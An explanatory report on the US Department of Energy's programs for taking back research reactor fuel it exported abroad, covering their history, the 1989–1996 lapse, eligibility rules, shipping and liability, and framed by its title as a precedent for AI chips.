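# The United States program for taking back research reactor fuel it had exported, and its use as a precedent for AI chips

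## What fuel did the United States export, and on what understanding about its return?

Since the mid-1950s the United States has supplied enriched uranium for research reactors in more than 40 countries, and for most of that time it has offered to take the uranium back after use. Under an earlier arrangement, foreign operators at first leased the uranium, later bought it, and could send it back for a charge. The US Department of Energy (DOE) renewed the offer in 1996 as the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program.

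A research reactor is a small nuclear reactor that generates no electricity. Its operators use it to test materials, train staff, do basic science and make radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry. The sites are small and have little room to store used fuel in their pools. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that an operator whose pool is full must either move some of the used fuel elsewhere or close the reactor. Operators therefore need somewhere to send the fuel, regardless of any concern about weapons.

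### Highly enriched and low-enriched uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Commercial power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), which cannot be used directly in a bomb. Most of the HEU that the United States exported for research reactors was enriched to 93 percent. According to GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982), about 25 kilograms of HEU is generally thought to be enough for one nuclear explosive.

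How easily someone could steal HEU depends on whether it has been in a reactor. Fresh fuel has not been in one and is only weakly radioactive. Spent fuel is radioactive enough to kill a person who stays near it, and it travels in heavy shielded casks. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a later report with the same main title, noted that DOE gave fresh fuel the highest priority in a sister program that returns Russian HEU to Russia, because fresh fuel is easier to handle and potentially to steal. A thief or a government would also need longer to make use of spent fuel, because they would first have to separate the uranium chemically. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimated that it would take 7 to 10 days to turn pure unirradiated HEU into a usable weapon material, and one to three months for irradiated HEU.

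Spent HEU fuel is still weapons material. Fuel that enters a reactor at 90 percent enrichment typically leaves it at 80 percent or more. US State Department and arms control officials argued in 1978 that even modest facilities, such as large hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive objects), could extract enough for one or more weapons a year. The agencies that commented on the 1982 audit were less worried, pointing out that only a few countries could reprocess such fuel and that most of it was held by close allies or members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1978 officials had already answered the second point by arguing that a terrorist group or a hostile state might seize the material from even the most responsible owner.

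### Atoms for Peace

The exports began under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and Congress authorized in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996), the formal notice that created the present program, describes a bargain in which the United States provided nuclear technology for peaceful uses, including research reactors and their fuel, and the recipients promised not to develop nuclear weapons. Another motive, according to Galan and Jackson's *History of the U.S. Origin Program and its Current End State* (2019), an account from inside the agency, was that a country that could get enriched uranium from the United States had less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

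The first reactors exported ran on fuel enriched to less than 20 percent. Operators then wanted more power from a core of a given size, which requires a higher concentration of uranium-235, so the United States supplied HEU enriched to 93 percent. By 1981, DOE's records showed exports of about 16,300 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU to 43 countries. Nearly four-fifths went to West Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Most of the other countries held a few kilograms or a few grams each.

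These totals are uncertain because GAO found DOE's central tracking system incomplete and inaccurate, with negative entries that officials could not explain. The system showed about 13,000 kilograms of American HEU in countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's figure for HEU under safeguards in those countries should have been larger, because it included material from all suppliers, but it was only about 11,000 kilograms.

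### From lease to sale

Before 1964, the United States leased the uranium to each country under an agreement that explicitly provided for the return of the spent fuel. After 1964, most agreements provided for a sale. American law was also moving toward private ownership at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* records that the government had kept title to the nuclear material in licensed domestic facilities, and that it gained authority to license commercial possession in 1964.

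The duty to return the fuel ended when the United States began selling it. GAO's *Return of Spent Nuclear Fuel from Foreign Research Reactors* (1984) found that the agreements did not require countries to send the fuel back, and that DOE let them return it if they chose. Owners could also store the fuel at the reactor or, if the agreement allowed, ship it to a foreign reprocessing plant.

After 1964, the United States mainly kept a set of vetoes over the fuel. The typical agreement barred any use in weapons, required safeguards, and forbade transfer to another country without American approval. Most agreements also made reprocessing depend on American consent or on a joint finding that safeguards would work, although the agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community let its members reprocess within the Community without asking. The United States could use its vetoes to block dangerous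 uses of the fuel, but not to make the owner send it back.

Congress tried to regain some control over exported material with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act required new agreements to give the United States the right to demand the material's return if a country without nuclear weapons set off a nuclear explosive or ended its safeguards agreement. New agreements with Peru and Indonesia also allowed the United States to recall some HEU if a surplus built up. But the Act left existing agreements in force until the other country agreed to change them, and few countries were in a hurry to do so. In 1982, virtually all American HEU exports were still made under agreements that had not been renegotiated.

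### The Off-Site Fuels Policy

The return of fuel that its owners had bought depended on a standing American offer, which became known as the Off-Site Fuels Policy. Galan and Jackson date the first acceptance of foreign spent HEU to 1958, but the 1994 audit gives 1968 as the year DOE began taking fuel back. The later date is probably that of the written policy rather than the first shipment, because the State Department, commenting on the 1982 audit, cited a 1968 notice in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) as the basis for taking HEU fuel back. The offer always had an end date, and later notices renewed it for a few years at a time.

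The Department of Energy's *Receipt and Financial Settlement Provisions for Nuclear Research Reactor Fuels* (1986) sets out the terms in full. DOE would accept fuel only if the uranium had been produced or enriched in the United States and commercial reprocessing was unavailable on reasonable terms. The policy covered only irradiated fuel, which excluded fresh HEU, although fresh HEU is easier to steal. The owner paid for transport and processing, and held title and generally bore liability until the fuel reached a DOE plant. For ordinary aluminum-clad HEU fuel, DOE charged $1,000 per kilogram of delivered weight, before adjustment for inflation, with a minimum of $44,500 per batch. Owners of small quantities could pool their fuel to reduce the effect of the minimum. DOE took the radioactive waste at no further charge.

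The owner could offset these charges with the value of the uranium. A spent fuel element still contained a good deal of uranium-235, which DOE recovered by dissolving the fuel at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina or at its Idaho laboratory. Under the arrangement GAO described in 1984, the owner received a credit for the recovered uranium on its next purchase of HEU. The terms of the 1986 notice were less generous, since DOE could choose either to compensate the owner in materials or services or to return the recovered uranium.

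The United States wanted to recover the uranium both to keep HEU from accumulating abroad and to use it. DOE sent the recovered uranium to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it was mixed with other HEU and turned into metal, and then to Savannah River as "driver fuel" for the reactors that made plutonium and tritium for the weapons program. The driver fuel supplied the radiation that converted other materials into plutonium and tritium, but did not itself become either. Uranium from foreign research reactors made up less than 1 percent of this fuel, so the weapons program hardly depended on it. But DOE did depend on the Savannah River reactors to use the uranium, since a DOE official at Oak Ridge told the auditors that they were its only use for driver fuel made from previously irradiated HEU. Idaho could also supply krypton, a gas used in leak tests, and DOE began sending returned fuel there for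 that reason during a shortage in 1982.

By the end of 1983, owners had returned about 1,500 of the roughly 16,700 kilograms exported, or 9 percent. The table shows the returns and the exports recorded up to 1981, both in kilograms of uranium-235.

| Country | Exported by 1981 | Returned by end of 1983 |
|---|---:|---:|
| West Germany | 6,207 | 139 |
| France | 4,550 | 452 |
| United Kingdom | 2,141 | less than 1 |
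| Canada | 1,393 | 303 |
| Japan | 1,022 | 110 |
| Italy | 344 | 22 |
| Belgium | 149 | 82 |
| Sweden | 133 | 180 |
| Netherlands | 73 | 137 |
| All others | 291 | 72 |
| Total | 16,303 | 1,497 |

Sweden and the Netherlands appear to have returned more than they received. The most likely explanation is that much of the uranium went first to fuel manufacturers in other countries, and the export records list those countries as the destination. The rows for individual countries are therefore a poor guide to how willing each was to return its fuel, and the total is more reliable.

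Even the total understates how much of the recoverable material owners returned, because a reactor consumes part of its uranium-235. Argonne National Laboratory, DOE's center for research reactor fuel, raised this objection to the 1982 audit. It estimated that fission might use up nearly half of the exported material and that processing losses might take nearly another fifth, leaving about 4,800 kilograms that could have been expected back. The 1,100 kilograms returned by then were 23 percent of that amount, compared with 7 percent of everything exported. The same method gives roughly 30 percent for the end of 1983. Some of the rest was still in reactors, where a single core can last for years, but well over half of what could have come back had not.

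Cost was the main reason given at the time for owners not returning their fuel. A Savannah River official estimated in 1982 that a country needed to ship about 100 kilograms at once to make the minimum charge worthwhile, and few owners outside the largest programs had that much. One arms control official wanted to abolish the minimum charge or vary it by country, but DOE replied that it had to recover its full costs and could not reduce the charges. Argonne thought that shipping deterred owners more than the processing charge did. When DOE and the State Department later surveyed the operators, they cited high shipping costs, high reprocessing costs, and doubts about American policy on reprocessing domestic research reactor fuel, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. DOE concluded that it had no direct control over any of these and planned no further action.

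### The conversion program

The aim of American policy had shifted from controlling HEU abroad to doing without it. In April 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would avoid new commitments to export significant quantities of HEU, except for projects of exceptional merit, and that the President would have to directly approve any supply above 15 kilograms. In 1978 DOE started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program, which develops LEU fuels and helps operators convert their reactors to use them. At the time, about 156 reactors worldwide used American uranium enriched to more than 70 percent, 54 of them in the United States.

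Conversion is difficult because LEU contains much less uranium-235. A manufacturer who switches from 93 to just under 20 percent enrichment must fit more than four times as much uranium into a fuel element of the same size to keep the same amount of uranium-235. That required new, denser fuels, which took years to develop and test. Operators had little to gain from converting, which was expensive and generally left them with a less capable reactor that cost more to run.

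According to the Department of Energy (DOE), foreign operators made it clear from the start that they would convert their reactors to low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel only if the United States continued to accept their spent fuel. DOE wrote this in 1996, while justifying a new take-back program, but evidence from the time supports it. In 1982 the existing take-back offer did not cover the new LEU fuels, and French operators told American officials that a guarantee to take them back would make conversion more attractive. The State Department warned that without such a commitment, major countries were unlikely to let their operators use LEU. The commitment mattered because in most countries a reactor could be licensed to run only if its operator could show that the spent fuel would be reprocessed or safely disposed of, and existing reprocessing plants might refuse the new fuel.

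DOE relented in February 1986 and opened the Off-Site Fuels Policy to LEU fuel until the end of 1992, citing a wish to encourage conversion as one of its reasons. The take-back offer still served to return HEU to the United States, but it was now also an incentive for foreign operators to stop using HEU. For that purpose, it had to cover LEU fuel, even though that fuel posed little weapons risk.

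DOE let the policy lapse at the end of 1988 for HEU and at the end of 1992 for LEU. Its replacement, the Acceptance Program, took effect on 13 May 1996. The general offer expired on 12 May 2019, as Galan and Jackson record, and only part of the program continues, until May 2029, through exemptions that DOE considers case by case. Under the program, DOE takes back spent aluminum-based fuel and spent fuel from TRIGA reactors, which the American company General Atomics designed, provided that the uranium was enriched in the United States. It charges a fee only to operators in high-income countries. DOE meant the program to be temporary. It wanted to recover as much American HEU as possible and to give operators time to convert to LEU and find another destination for the LEU fuel they would use afterwards.

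## Why did the United States stop taking fuel back, and why did it start again in 1996?

DOE concluded that it could not renew the Off-Site Fuels Policy until it had studied the environmental effects, so it let the policy lapse. It did not finish the study until 1996. For more than seven years, the United States took back no spent HEU fuel except through a small emergency program that DOE approved in 1994.

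### The environmental review

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US agency can begin with a short environmental assessment of its plan. It may go ahead if the assessment supports a "finding of no significant impact". Otherwise it must write a full environmental impact statement, which involves public comment and usually takes years. DOE began with the short assessment, which it published in February 1991, two years after the HEU offer had expired, with a proposed finding of no significant impact. Environmental groups objected, and many members of the public told DOE that a new long-term policy needed a full statement. A DOE official told GAO for its 1994 audit that the department then took no further action on the renewal until April 1992.

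That month DOE announced that it would phase out reprocessing. While DOE ran reprocessing plants for the weapons program, dissolving some foreign fuel as well had cost it very little. Now it would have to store any fuel it took back and eventually bury it in a repository that did not yet exist. A preliminary estimate put the cost at $3,500 per kilogram, compared with the $1,000 that DOE used to charge. But the quantity was small. GAO estimated the eligible fuel at about 75 metric tons, less than a tenth of a percent of the 96,000 tons of spent fuel that DOE expected the United States to have for disposal by 2020.

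The Department of Energy (DOE) decided in mid-1993 to prepare a full environmental impact statement. It held nine public meetings on what the statement should cover and 17 hearings on the draft, which drew about 5,000 written comments. The *Final Environmental Impact Statement on a Proposed Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation Policy* (1996) ran to about 4,000 pages, more than half of them public comments and DOE's replies. The Acceptance Program started in May 1996, less than three years after DOE decided to prepare the statement. More than four years of the gap in fuel returns had passed before DOE began.

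### Full storage pools

The reactors kept producing spent fuel. BR2, a large research reactor at Mol in Belgium, was one of the first to run out of room. In October 1992 its managers wrote to the Secretary of Energy that DOE might be reneging on its obligations and that they were considering reprocessing. By the time they wrote again in September 1993, the licensing authorities had found the storage pool overloaded, and the reactor would have to close unless 144 spent fuel elements left the pool by the end of the year. The managers were negotiating with AEA Technology, a British government body that reprocessed HEU fuel at Dounreay in Scotland, but they offered to reconsider if DOE guaranteed by 1 October that it would take the fuel.

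DOE did not answer the letter. Its officials later told GAO they had been busy drafting an environmental assessment. BR2 signed the contract with AEA Technology, and on 26 October the Secretary of Energy approved emergency provisions that let DOE take the fuel before finishing the assessment. DOE offered to pay up to $600,000 towards cancelling the British contract and to charge BR2 less than the full cost of taking the fuel. BR2 might have accepted this offer in September, but it now refused. The DOE officials attributed the refusal to political pressure from the British authorities.

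A German operator sent 132 elements to Dounreay that same autumn, explaining that he could no longer rely on the United States to renew its policy. German licensing authorities required a firm plan for the spent fuel, and operators had until then satisfied them by pointing to DOE's past practice.

The operators of eleven other reactors, in Europe and Australia, told DOE that they would also have to shut down or reprocess their fuel unless it took back at least 970 elements by the end of 1995. An American delegation visited the reactors in January 1994, and DOE concluded that taking 359 elements from nine of them would be enough. Some of the difference was probably fuel that had already gone to Scotland, but the operators had also asked for more than they strictly needed, which is a reason to treat their other warnings with some caution.

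GAO also reported that DOE officials expected countries whose reactors had to close to accuse the United States of breaking its commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to share peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty was due to expire in 1995, and a conference that year would decide whether to extend it. The conference extended it indefinitely in May 1995, a year before the Acceptance Program began, so the full program was not needed for that outcome, although the emergency shipments may have helped.

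### The urgent-relief shipments

DOE responded to the storage crisis with a separate, much smaller program that needed only a short assessment. In October 1993 it proposed taking up to 700 elements. DOE's *Proposed Urgent-Relief Acceptance of a Limited Amount of Spent Fuel* (1994) acknowledged that many commenters saw no need for the United States to take the fuel at all. DOE reduced the number to 448 after the delegation's visits, and in April 1994 it settled on 409 HEU elements from eight reactors in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. BR2 was no longer on the list.

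The fuel was to go by sea to an Army port in North Carolina and then by rail to an existing storage pool at Savannah River. South Carolina sued in September 1994 (Perry 1995), but DOE had carried out two shipments by the time it adopted the full program. To save storage space for the foreign fuel, DOE asked the operators of eight American university reactors to postpone converting them to LEU and to keep their spent fuel on site.

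### Did conversion depend on return?

The Department of Energy argued in its Record of Decision that refusing the fuel would keep HEU in civilian use. An operator with a full storage pool and no way to return the fuel would send it for reprocessing, and the HEU separated there could go into new reactor fuel. Because no foreign plant could reprocess the new high-density LEU fuel, an operator who relied on reprocessing would have to keep using HEU or go back to it. Conversion to LEU would stall, more HEU would be traded, and there would be more chances to divert it to a weapons program.

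According to the Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (1994), which approved the urgent-relief shipments, only two of the eight operators with full pools had the option of reprocessing their fuel, and one of them would have needed American permission. The other six faced closure because they either had no right to reprocess or could not get regulatory approval in time. Several operators were considering building dry storage instead, and at least one was already storing spent HEU fuel that way, but many feared that applying for a license would provoke opposition to the reactor itself.

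DOE expected reactor closures to damage the reputation of the United States as a reliable partner, leading operators elsewhere to give up converting or go back to HEU. The closures themselves would not directly have defeated the aim of the conversion program, since a closed reactor uses no more HEU, although the spent fuel would have stayed where it was. DOE's argument is plausible but weaker than the one about reprocessing, because it depends on how operators would respond to the closure of other reactors.

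There is better evidence that reprocessing put HEU back into circulation. According to the Dounreay Stakeholder Group (2019), a local body that follows the site's decommissioning, Dounreay's contracts with foreign reactors required the recovered nuclear material to go back to the customer. The German operator expected to receive 16 kilograms of HEU from his 132 elements, about two-thirds of the amount generally thought enough for a nuclear explosive. He offered to sell it to DOE, which at first declined for lack of money and later reconsidered.

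The plant could have avoided this by mixing the recovered HEU with other uranium until it was LEU. DOE considered that solution but could not enforce it where the European Atomic Energy Community's agreement applied. That agreement was due to expire in December 1995, and the United States was already negotiating a new one. The new agreement could have required dilution, but only if the Europeans consented, and it would have come too late for the reactors whose pools were full in 1993.

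The evidence supported DOE's position on the new LEU fuel. AEA Technology, which ran the only plant then available for reprocessing research reactor fuel, at Dounreay, told GAO that it would reprocess only HEU elements. An operator who converted to LEU would thus lose access to reprocessing just when the United States had stopped taking the fuel. But the future of HEU reprocessing was uncertain too. AEA Technology told GAO that it might have to close the plant if reactor operators did not make new commitments by the spring of 1994, and Dounreay's managers gave up reprocessing in 2001. An operator who had kept using HEU in order to reprocess there would have had to find another solution within a few years.

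The claim that operators would stop converting is the hardest to test, because the evidence from the lapse is mixed. By January 1994, 12 foreign reactors with a power of at least one megawatt had fully converted to LEU. According to GAO's list, nine of the 12 finished in 1990 or later, after the United States had stopped taking back HEU fuel, and seven of those nine had also begun after it stopped. Three of the largest, in Canada, Japan and Sweden, finished in 1993 or 1994, after the offer had lapsed for LEU fuel too. Those three accounted for about two-thirds of the uranium-235 that the 12 reactors used each year.

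Conversions continued despite the lapse, but the return of fuel may still have mattered to operators. Converting a reactor takes years, and some of these operators had probably committed to it before the old policy lapsed. Until the end of 1992 an operator could still send back LEU fuel, so the policy favored those who converted. Operators could also reasonably expect a renewal, since DOE had renewed the offer every time before and had published a proposal in 1991 to renew it again.

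Later figures suggest that conversion did slow down. GAO's tables list 17 foreign reactors, large and small, as wholly or partly converted in January 1994. *Status of the United States Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Program*, an early 1997 paper by Chacey, Zeitoun and Saris (a DOE official and two contractors), gives a total of 26, including nine in the United States, which again leaves 17 abroad. If both counts used the same definition, no further foreign reactor began converting in those three years, although operators in Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey had ordered LEU fuel and planned to start in 1994. This delayed effect would be expected if operators were waiting to see whether the United States would take their fuel.

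DOE also relied on statements from operators, several of whom told it that they would cancel or delay conversion if the United States did not accept their fuel. Some who had already converted asked GAO's auditors why they should stay with LEU. They could buy HEU within Europe and perhaps from Russia. But operators had an obvious interest in making such statements, and neither GAO nor DOE named a reactor that had gone back to HEU.

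The two reactors that reprocessed in 1993 are poor examples of the danger. BR2 could not convert because no suitable LEU fuel existed for it. GAO did not name the German reactor, but it was probably FRG-1, which had asked DOE to take exactly 132 elements and then dropped off the list of urgent cases. FRG-1 had finished converting in 1991, so its operator was disposing of old HEU fuel and would have faced DOE's dilemma only later, when the pool filled with LEU fuel that Dounreay would not accept.

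Other things besides fuel return also affected operators' willingness to convert. In 1993 an Assistant Secretary of State warned DOE that its own continued use of HEU sent a damaging signal to the governments it was asking to give HEU up. All four of DOE's research reactors still used HEU, as did 30 of the 35 American university reactors that leased HEU fuel from DOE. DOE officials admitted to GAO that this was unfair to the foreign operators who had converted.

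### The alternatives to bringing the fuel home

The impact statement compared accepting the fuel in the United States with several alternatives. Under the no-action alternative, the United States would neither take the fuel nor help anyone else manage it. It could instead help other countries store the fuel abroad, or arrange for plants at Dounreay and at Marcoule in France to reprocess it under international inspection. After reprocessing, the plants would dilute the recovered HEU to LEU, and the waste would go to the country that had used the fuel, or to the United States if that country could not take it. A mixed plan would send as much fuel as possible to the European plants and the rest to the United States.

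The Record of Decision used a single sentence to reject both taking no action and storing the fuel overseas, as inconsistent with nonproliferation policy. Overseas storage deserved a fuller response, since it would have created no separated HEU. In 1994, DOE had rejected helping European reactors expand their storage on the grounds that nobody could build and license the new space before the pools were full. That was a good reason in urgent cases, but it was less convincing for a policy meant to run for ten years or more.

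DOE gave four reasons for rejecting overseas reprocessing. Reactor operators would have no incentive to use LEU, reprocessing plants might produce more HEU for trade, many countries could not manage the returned waste, and the United States could not impose conditions on the operators or the reprocessing firms. The plan in the impact statement already addressed the second and third problems by diluting the HEU and letting the United States take waste that had nowhere else to go. DOE's real objections were that it could not make others carry out the plan and that, even if they did so perfectly, the LEU fuel would still have nowhere to go. It rejected the mixed plan on similar grounds. If the fuel came to the United States, DOE would control every step, directly or through its contracts with the operators.

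When DOE identified the environmentally preferable alternative, as federal rules require, it nevertheless ranked managing the fuel overseas second only to taking no action. The ranking was based on effects in the United States, so any plan that kept the fuel elsewhere was bound to do well. The differences between the alternatives were also tiny. For the urgent-relief shipments, DOE had estimated a chance of about one in 450,000 that radiation would cause a single fatal cancer among all the ships' crews. DOE concluded that the environmental effects gave no basis for choosing between the alternatives and decided on policy grounds.

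### Why take fuel from rich allies?

Many commenters on the draft accepted the aim of reducing HEU but asked why the United States should take fuel from allies that could look after it themselves. Matos (1994), in *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories*, estimated the eligible fuel at 104 reactors in 41 countries, and DOE classed 17 of those countries as high-income economies. DOE conceded in January 1994 that the European countries in the urgent-relief program were not themselves a proliferation concern, but replied that they exported research reactors and fuel to developing countries and that their participation in the conversion program had helped make LEU acceptable worldwide.

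DOE studied a version of the policy that would have covered only countries that were not high-income. It concluded that this would strongly encourage the use of HEU in richer countries and expose the United States to the charge that it was breaking its treaty commitments. It would also have left out most of the spent HEU fuel, which was in Canada, Japan and the European Community. DOE rejected an offer limited to HEU fuel because operators who had already converted would have had nowhere to send their LEU fuel, while those who had kept using HEU could have returned theirs.

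Even if rich allies could manage their own fuel, these replies raise a concern about how they would probably do it. Reprocessing was most realistic for operators in countries with nuclear power programs, because those countries already had arrangements for radioactive waste. The operators best able to manage without American help were therefore the most likely to put separated HEU back into trade. This justified offering to take their fuel, but not necessarily at American expense, and DOE decided to charge them a fee.

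The first shipment under the new policy arrived in September 1996, with six casks from Germany, Sweden and Switzerland and two from Chile and Colombia. Chacey and colleagues wrote that, after the long interruption, DOE's managers and the other officials involved saw restoring international confidence in the American offer as a key to its success.

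## Who could send fuel back, and how is a shipment made?

An operator could return spent fuel under the Acceptance Program if the United States had enriched the uranium, the reactor was in one of 41 listed countries, and the operator had stopped using HEU or agreed to stop where that was technically possible. The Department of Energy set these conditions in its 1996 Record of Decision. The Department wanted to bring American HEU back and to give operators a reason to stop using it, and most of the detailed rules serve one of these aims.

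### The eligibility rules

The uranium had to have been enriched in the United States, but it did not matter who had mined it or made it into fuel elements. DOE did not offer to accept HEU from other suppliers, such as Russia and the United Kingdom, so an operator who had bought fuel from two countries might be able to return only part of it. Of the two eligible fuel types, aluminum-based fuel would go to South Carolina and TRIGA fuel to Idaho.

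The list of eligible countries covered those that had received American fuel, whether or not they were allies. It included Iran, Pakistan and Zaire, as well as Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe.

What DOE would accept from a reactor depended mainly on the reactor's situation when the policy took effect on 13 May 1996.

| Situation of the reactor | Spent fuel accepted | Condition |
|---|---|---|
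| Running on LEU, or already converting | HEU and LEU | None on conversion |
| Running on HEU, able to convert | HEU and LEU | Agreement to convert |
| Running on HEU, no suitable LEU fuel | HEU | None on conversion |
| Lifetime core | HEU | None on conversion |
| Closing while the policy is in force | HEU | A specific closing date |
| Already shut down | HEU and LEU | None on conversion |
| Started after the policy took effect | None | |

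An operator who could convert but refused could not send back any fuel, including HEU. This rule gave operators a reason to convert, but it also meant the least cooperative owners' HEU would stay abroad. Operators still using HEU had to sign an agreement with DOE that set milestones and a schedule for conversion. The Record of Decision contains no penalty for missing a milestone, although DOE could presumably have refused the operator's later fuel.

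The exceptions covered reactors for which a promise to convert would have been impossible or pointless. No LEU fuel yet existed for some powerful reactors, such as BR2 in Belgium. A reactor with a lifetime core needs no more HEU because it runs on its original fuel until it closes, and a reactor that is about to close will soon stop needing it.

DOE applied a similar condition to targets, the pieces of uranium that operators irradiate to make medical isotopes. It would accept about 0.6 metric tons of this material, most of it from Canada, but only from operators who formally committed to using LEU targets. They had to commit while suitable ones were still under development.

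An operator with both HEU and LEU spent fuel had to send all the HEU before any of the LEU. Otherwise it could have used the limited shipping period to clear LEU out of its pool and kept the HEU. DOE allowed exceptions in special circumstances, such as when LEU elements had deteriorated so far that a delay would endanger health or safety.

Fresh fuel now qualified, although the Off-Site Fuels Policy had excluded it. DOE would treat fresh fuel from an eligible reactor as if it were spent fuel, because fresh fuel was at greater risk of theft.

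DOE gave no separate reason for excluding reactors that started up after the policy took effect, but the rule fits its stated intention not to take foreign fuel indefinitely. Someone planning a new reactor could arrange for the disposal of its fuel before building it. In 2004 DOE made an exception for Australia, agreeing to include a small number of fuel elements from the reactor that was to replace the country's old one.

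The ceiling for the whole program was 19.2 metric tons of heavy metal (MTHM), which counts only the weight of the uranium. DOE expected this to arrive in up to about 22,700 fuel elements, averaging roughly 850 grams of uranium each. About 18.2 MTHM was aluminum-based fuel and 1 MTHM was TRIGA fuel. DOE calculated the ceiling by adding the fuel already in storage at the reactors to what it expected them to discharge over the next ten years. The ceiling was therefore an estimate of all eligible fuel, so operators did not have to compete for a share.

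### Why the program took LEU

LEU posed little weapons risk, but a reactor would discharge only LEU fuel after conversion, so an offer limited to HEU would have put operators who converted at a disadvantage. Taking the LEU was in effect part of what DOE offered operators in return for converting. DOE limited this commitment by accepting only fuel that reactors discharged within a fixed period.

### Gap material

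The rule on American enrichment left some HEU with nowhere to go, so in January 2009 DOE widened the program to cover what it called gap material. The Department of Energy's *Revised Record of Decision for the Environmental Impact Statement* (2009) allowed DOE to accept up to 1 MTHM of spent fuel from foreign research reactors if the fuel contained HEU from another supplier, or American HEU that the 1996 impact statement had not considered. The decision also covered fresh HEU from other suppliers, which would go to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, instead of Savannah River.

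Gap material had to meet four conditions. It had to pose a threat to national security, be susceptible to use in an improvised nuclear device, present a high risk of terrorist threat, and have no other reasonable way of being secured against theft or diversion. DOE decided case by case whether the risk justified bringing the material to the United States. Under the 1996 rules, by contrast, an operator who met the published terms could expect DOE to take its fuel without anyone having to show that a particular batch was dangerous. The decision to accept gap material was not intended to promote conversion, and it did not cover LEU from other suppliers.

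The overall ceiling stayed at 19.2 MTHM. Some countries with eligible fuel had chosen not to take part, which left room under the ceiling. DOE therefore decided it did not need a new environmental impact statement and relied on a shorter review, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Supplement Analysis for the U.S. Disposition of Gap Material* (2009).

### From the reactor to the cask

Before a reactor's first shipment, DOE usually sends a team to look at the site. *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Reactor Site Assessments* (Messick, Stump and Brown) describes the visits made in the first 18 months of the program. DOE visited reactors in countries that were not high-income, and reactors in high-income countries that had never returned fuel. Staff from Savannah River visited sites with aluminum-based fuel, and staff from Idaho visited sites with TRIGA fuel. Officials from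 the State Department, the US arms control agency or the IAEA sometimes joined them.

Several weeks before the visit, DOE usually sent the operator draft contract clauses with two technical appendices. One set out what DOE needed to know about the fuel before accepting it, and the other did the same for the transport cask. The operator could then fill in the data on its fuel before the visit.

The team leader opened the meeting by explaining the policy. According to Messick and colleagues, the leader also stressed that the delegation had not come to promote closing the reactor, which operators might reasonably have suspected. The two sides then went through a checklist and toured the building to see whether its equipment could handle the packing. After the tour, the team generally split into three groups. One discussed the contract and a tentative date, another discussed security on the route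 to the port, and the third inspected the fuel.

The condition of the fuel determines how the operator must pack it. A damaged element may have to be sealed in a can before it can travel. Where possible, both sides signed minutes of their meeting, and DOE then listed the remaining tasks and checked that they were done. Specialists often returned to inspect the fuel more closely and to examine the country's transport network and security forces. The contract between DOE and the operator sets the terms of the return, including where the United States takes ownership of the fuel.

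The transport cask must meet international safety regulations and have a certificate from the US Department of Transportation. Fuel that has just left a reactor is too radioactive to ship, so the operator has to let it decay first. DOE also limits the radioactivity in each cask so that an accident could not release more than the 1996 impact statement assumed. The radiation measured at the surface of the casks has been well below the level assumed in that statement.

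### By sea, rail and road

DOE expected about 80 percent of the spent fuel to arrive through the Charleston Naval Weapons Station in South Carolina and about 5 percent through the Concord Naval Weapons Station in California. The other 15 percent would come overland from Canada. DOE preferred military ports because they were more secure, and it chose the two closest to the storage sites. Commercial cargo lines do not call at military ports, so much of the fuel has to travel on chartered ships, which cost more.

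The fuel could travel on general cargo ships. DOE found no difference in risk between these and ships built for nuclear material, and it considered warships unnecessary. It wanted as few voyages as possible, to save money and to reassure people near the ports, so it planned to combine casks from several reactors. At first it allowed up to eight casks on a ship, and in 2000 it raised the limit. DOE expected 721 cask loads of spent fuel to come by sea, in at most 150 to 300 shipments through Charleston and five through Concord. That works out to between two and five casks per voyage, well below the original limit of eight.

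The main measurable risk on a normal voyage is radiation exposure for people who work close to the casks. Shipping contractors must record which crew members, port workers and drivers take part, and replace anyone whose dose could approach 100 millirem in a year, the American limit for members of the public.

The cask leaves the port by rail or truck. Trucks had carried most of the fuel for more than 20 years under the Off-Site Fuels Policy, but many people near the ports preferred rail, and DOE committed to using rail where it could. Before each shipment, DOE has to prepare a transportation plan with state, tribal and local officials. The plan covers the route, the schedule, the emergency arrangements and any training or equipment that local responders need. The fuel goes into storage at Savannah River or Idaho until DOE processes it or finds a permanent place for it.

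### When the fuel becomes American property

DOE considered taking title to the fuel at the reactor, at the edge of American territorial waters, at the port or at the storage site. In May 1996 it decided to take title at the port after the cask was unloaded, or at the border crossing if the fuel came by land from Canada. Taking title earlier could have made the US government liable for an accident in a foreign country or on the high seas, and DOE saw no advantage in doing so. It rejected the edge of territorial waters because it could not always control when a ship crossed it, for example in a storm.

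The place matters because of the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that indemnifies companies against claims from a nuclear accident. Inside the United States, the Act covers a fuel shipment whoever owns the fuel. Elsewhere, it applies only if the United States owns the fuel and is using it, or has it under contract. Under the May 1996 rule, therefore, the voyage was covered only by whatever insurance the reactor operator could buy.

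The rule caused problems almost at once. DOE wanted to collect casks from several South American countries on one ship, and the governments of Chile, Brazil and Colombia asked who would be liable if one country's fuel caused damage in another's territory. DOE also learned that nobody could find a shipowner willing to carry the fuel without Price-Anderson cover.

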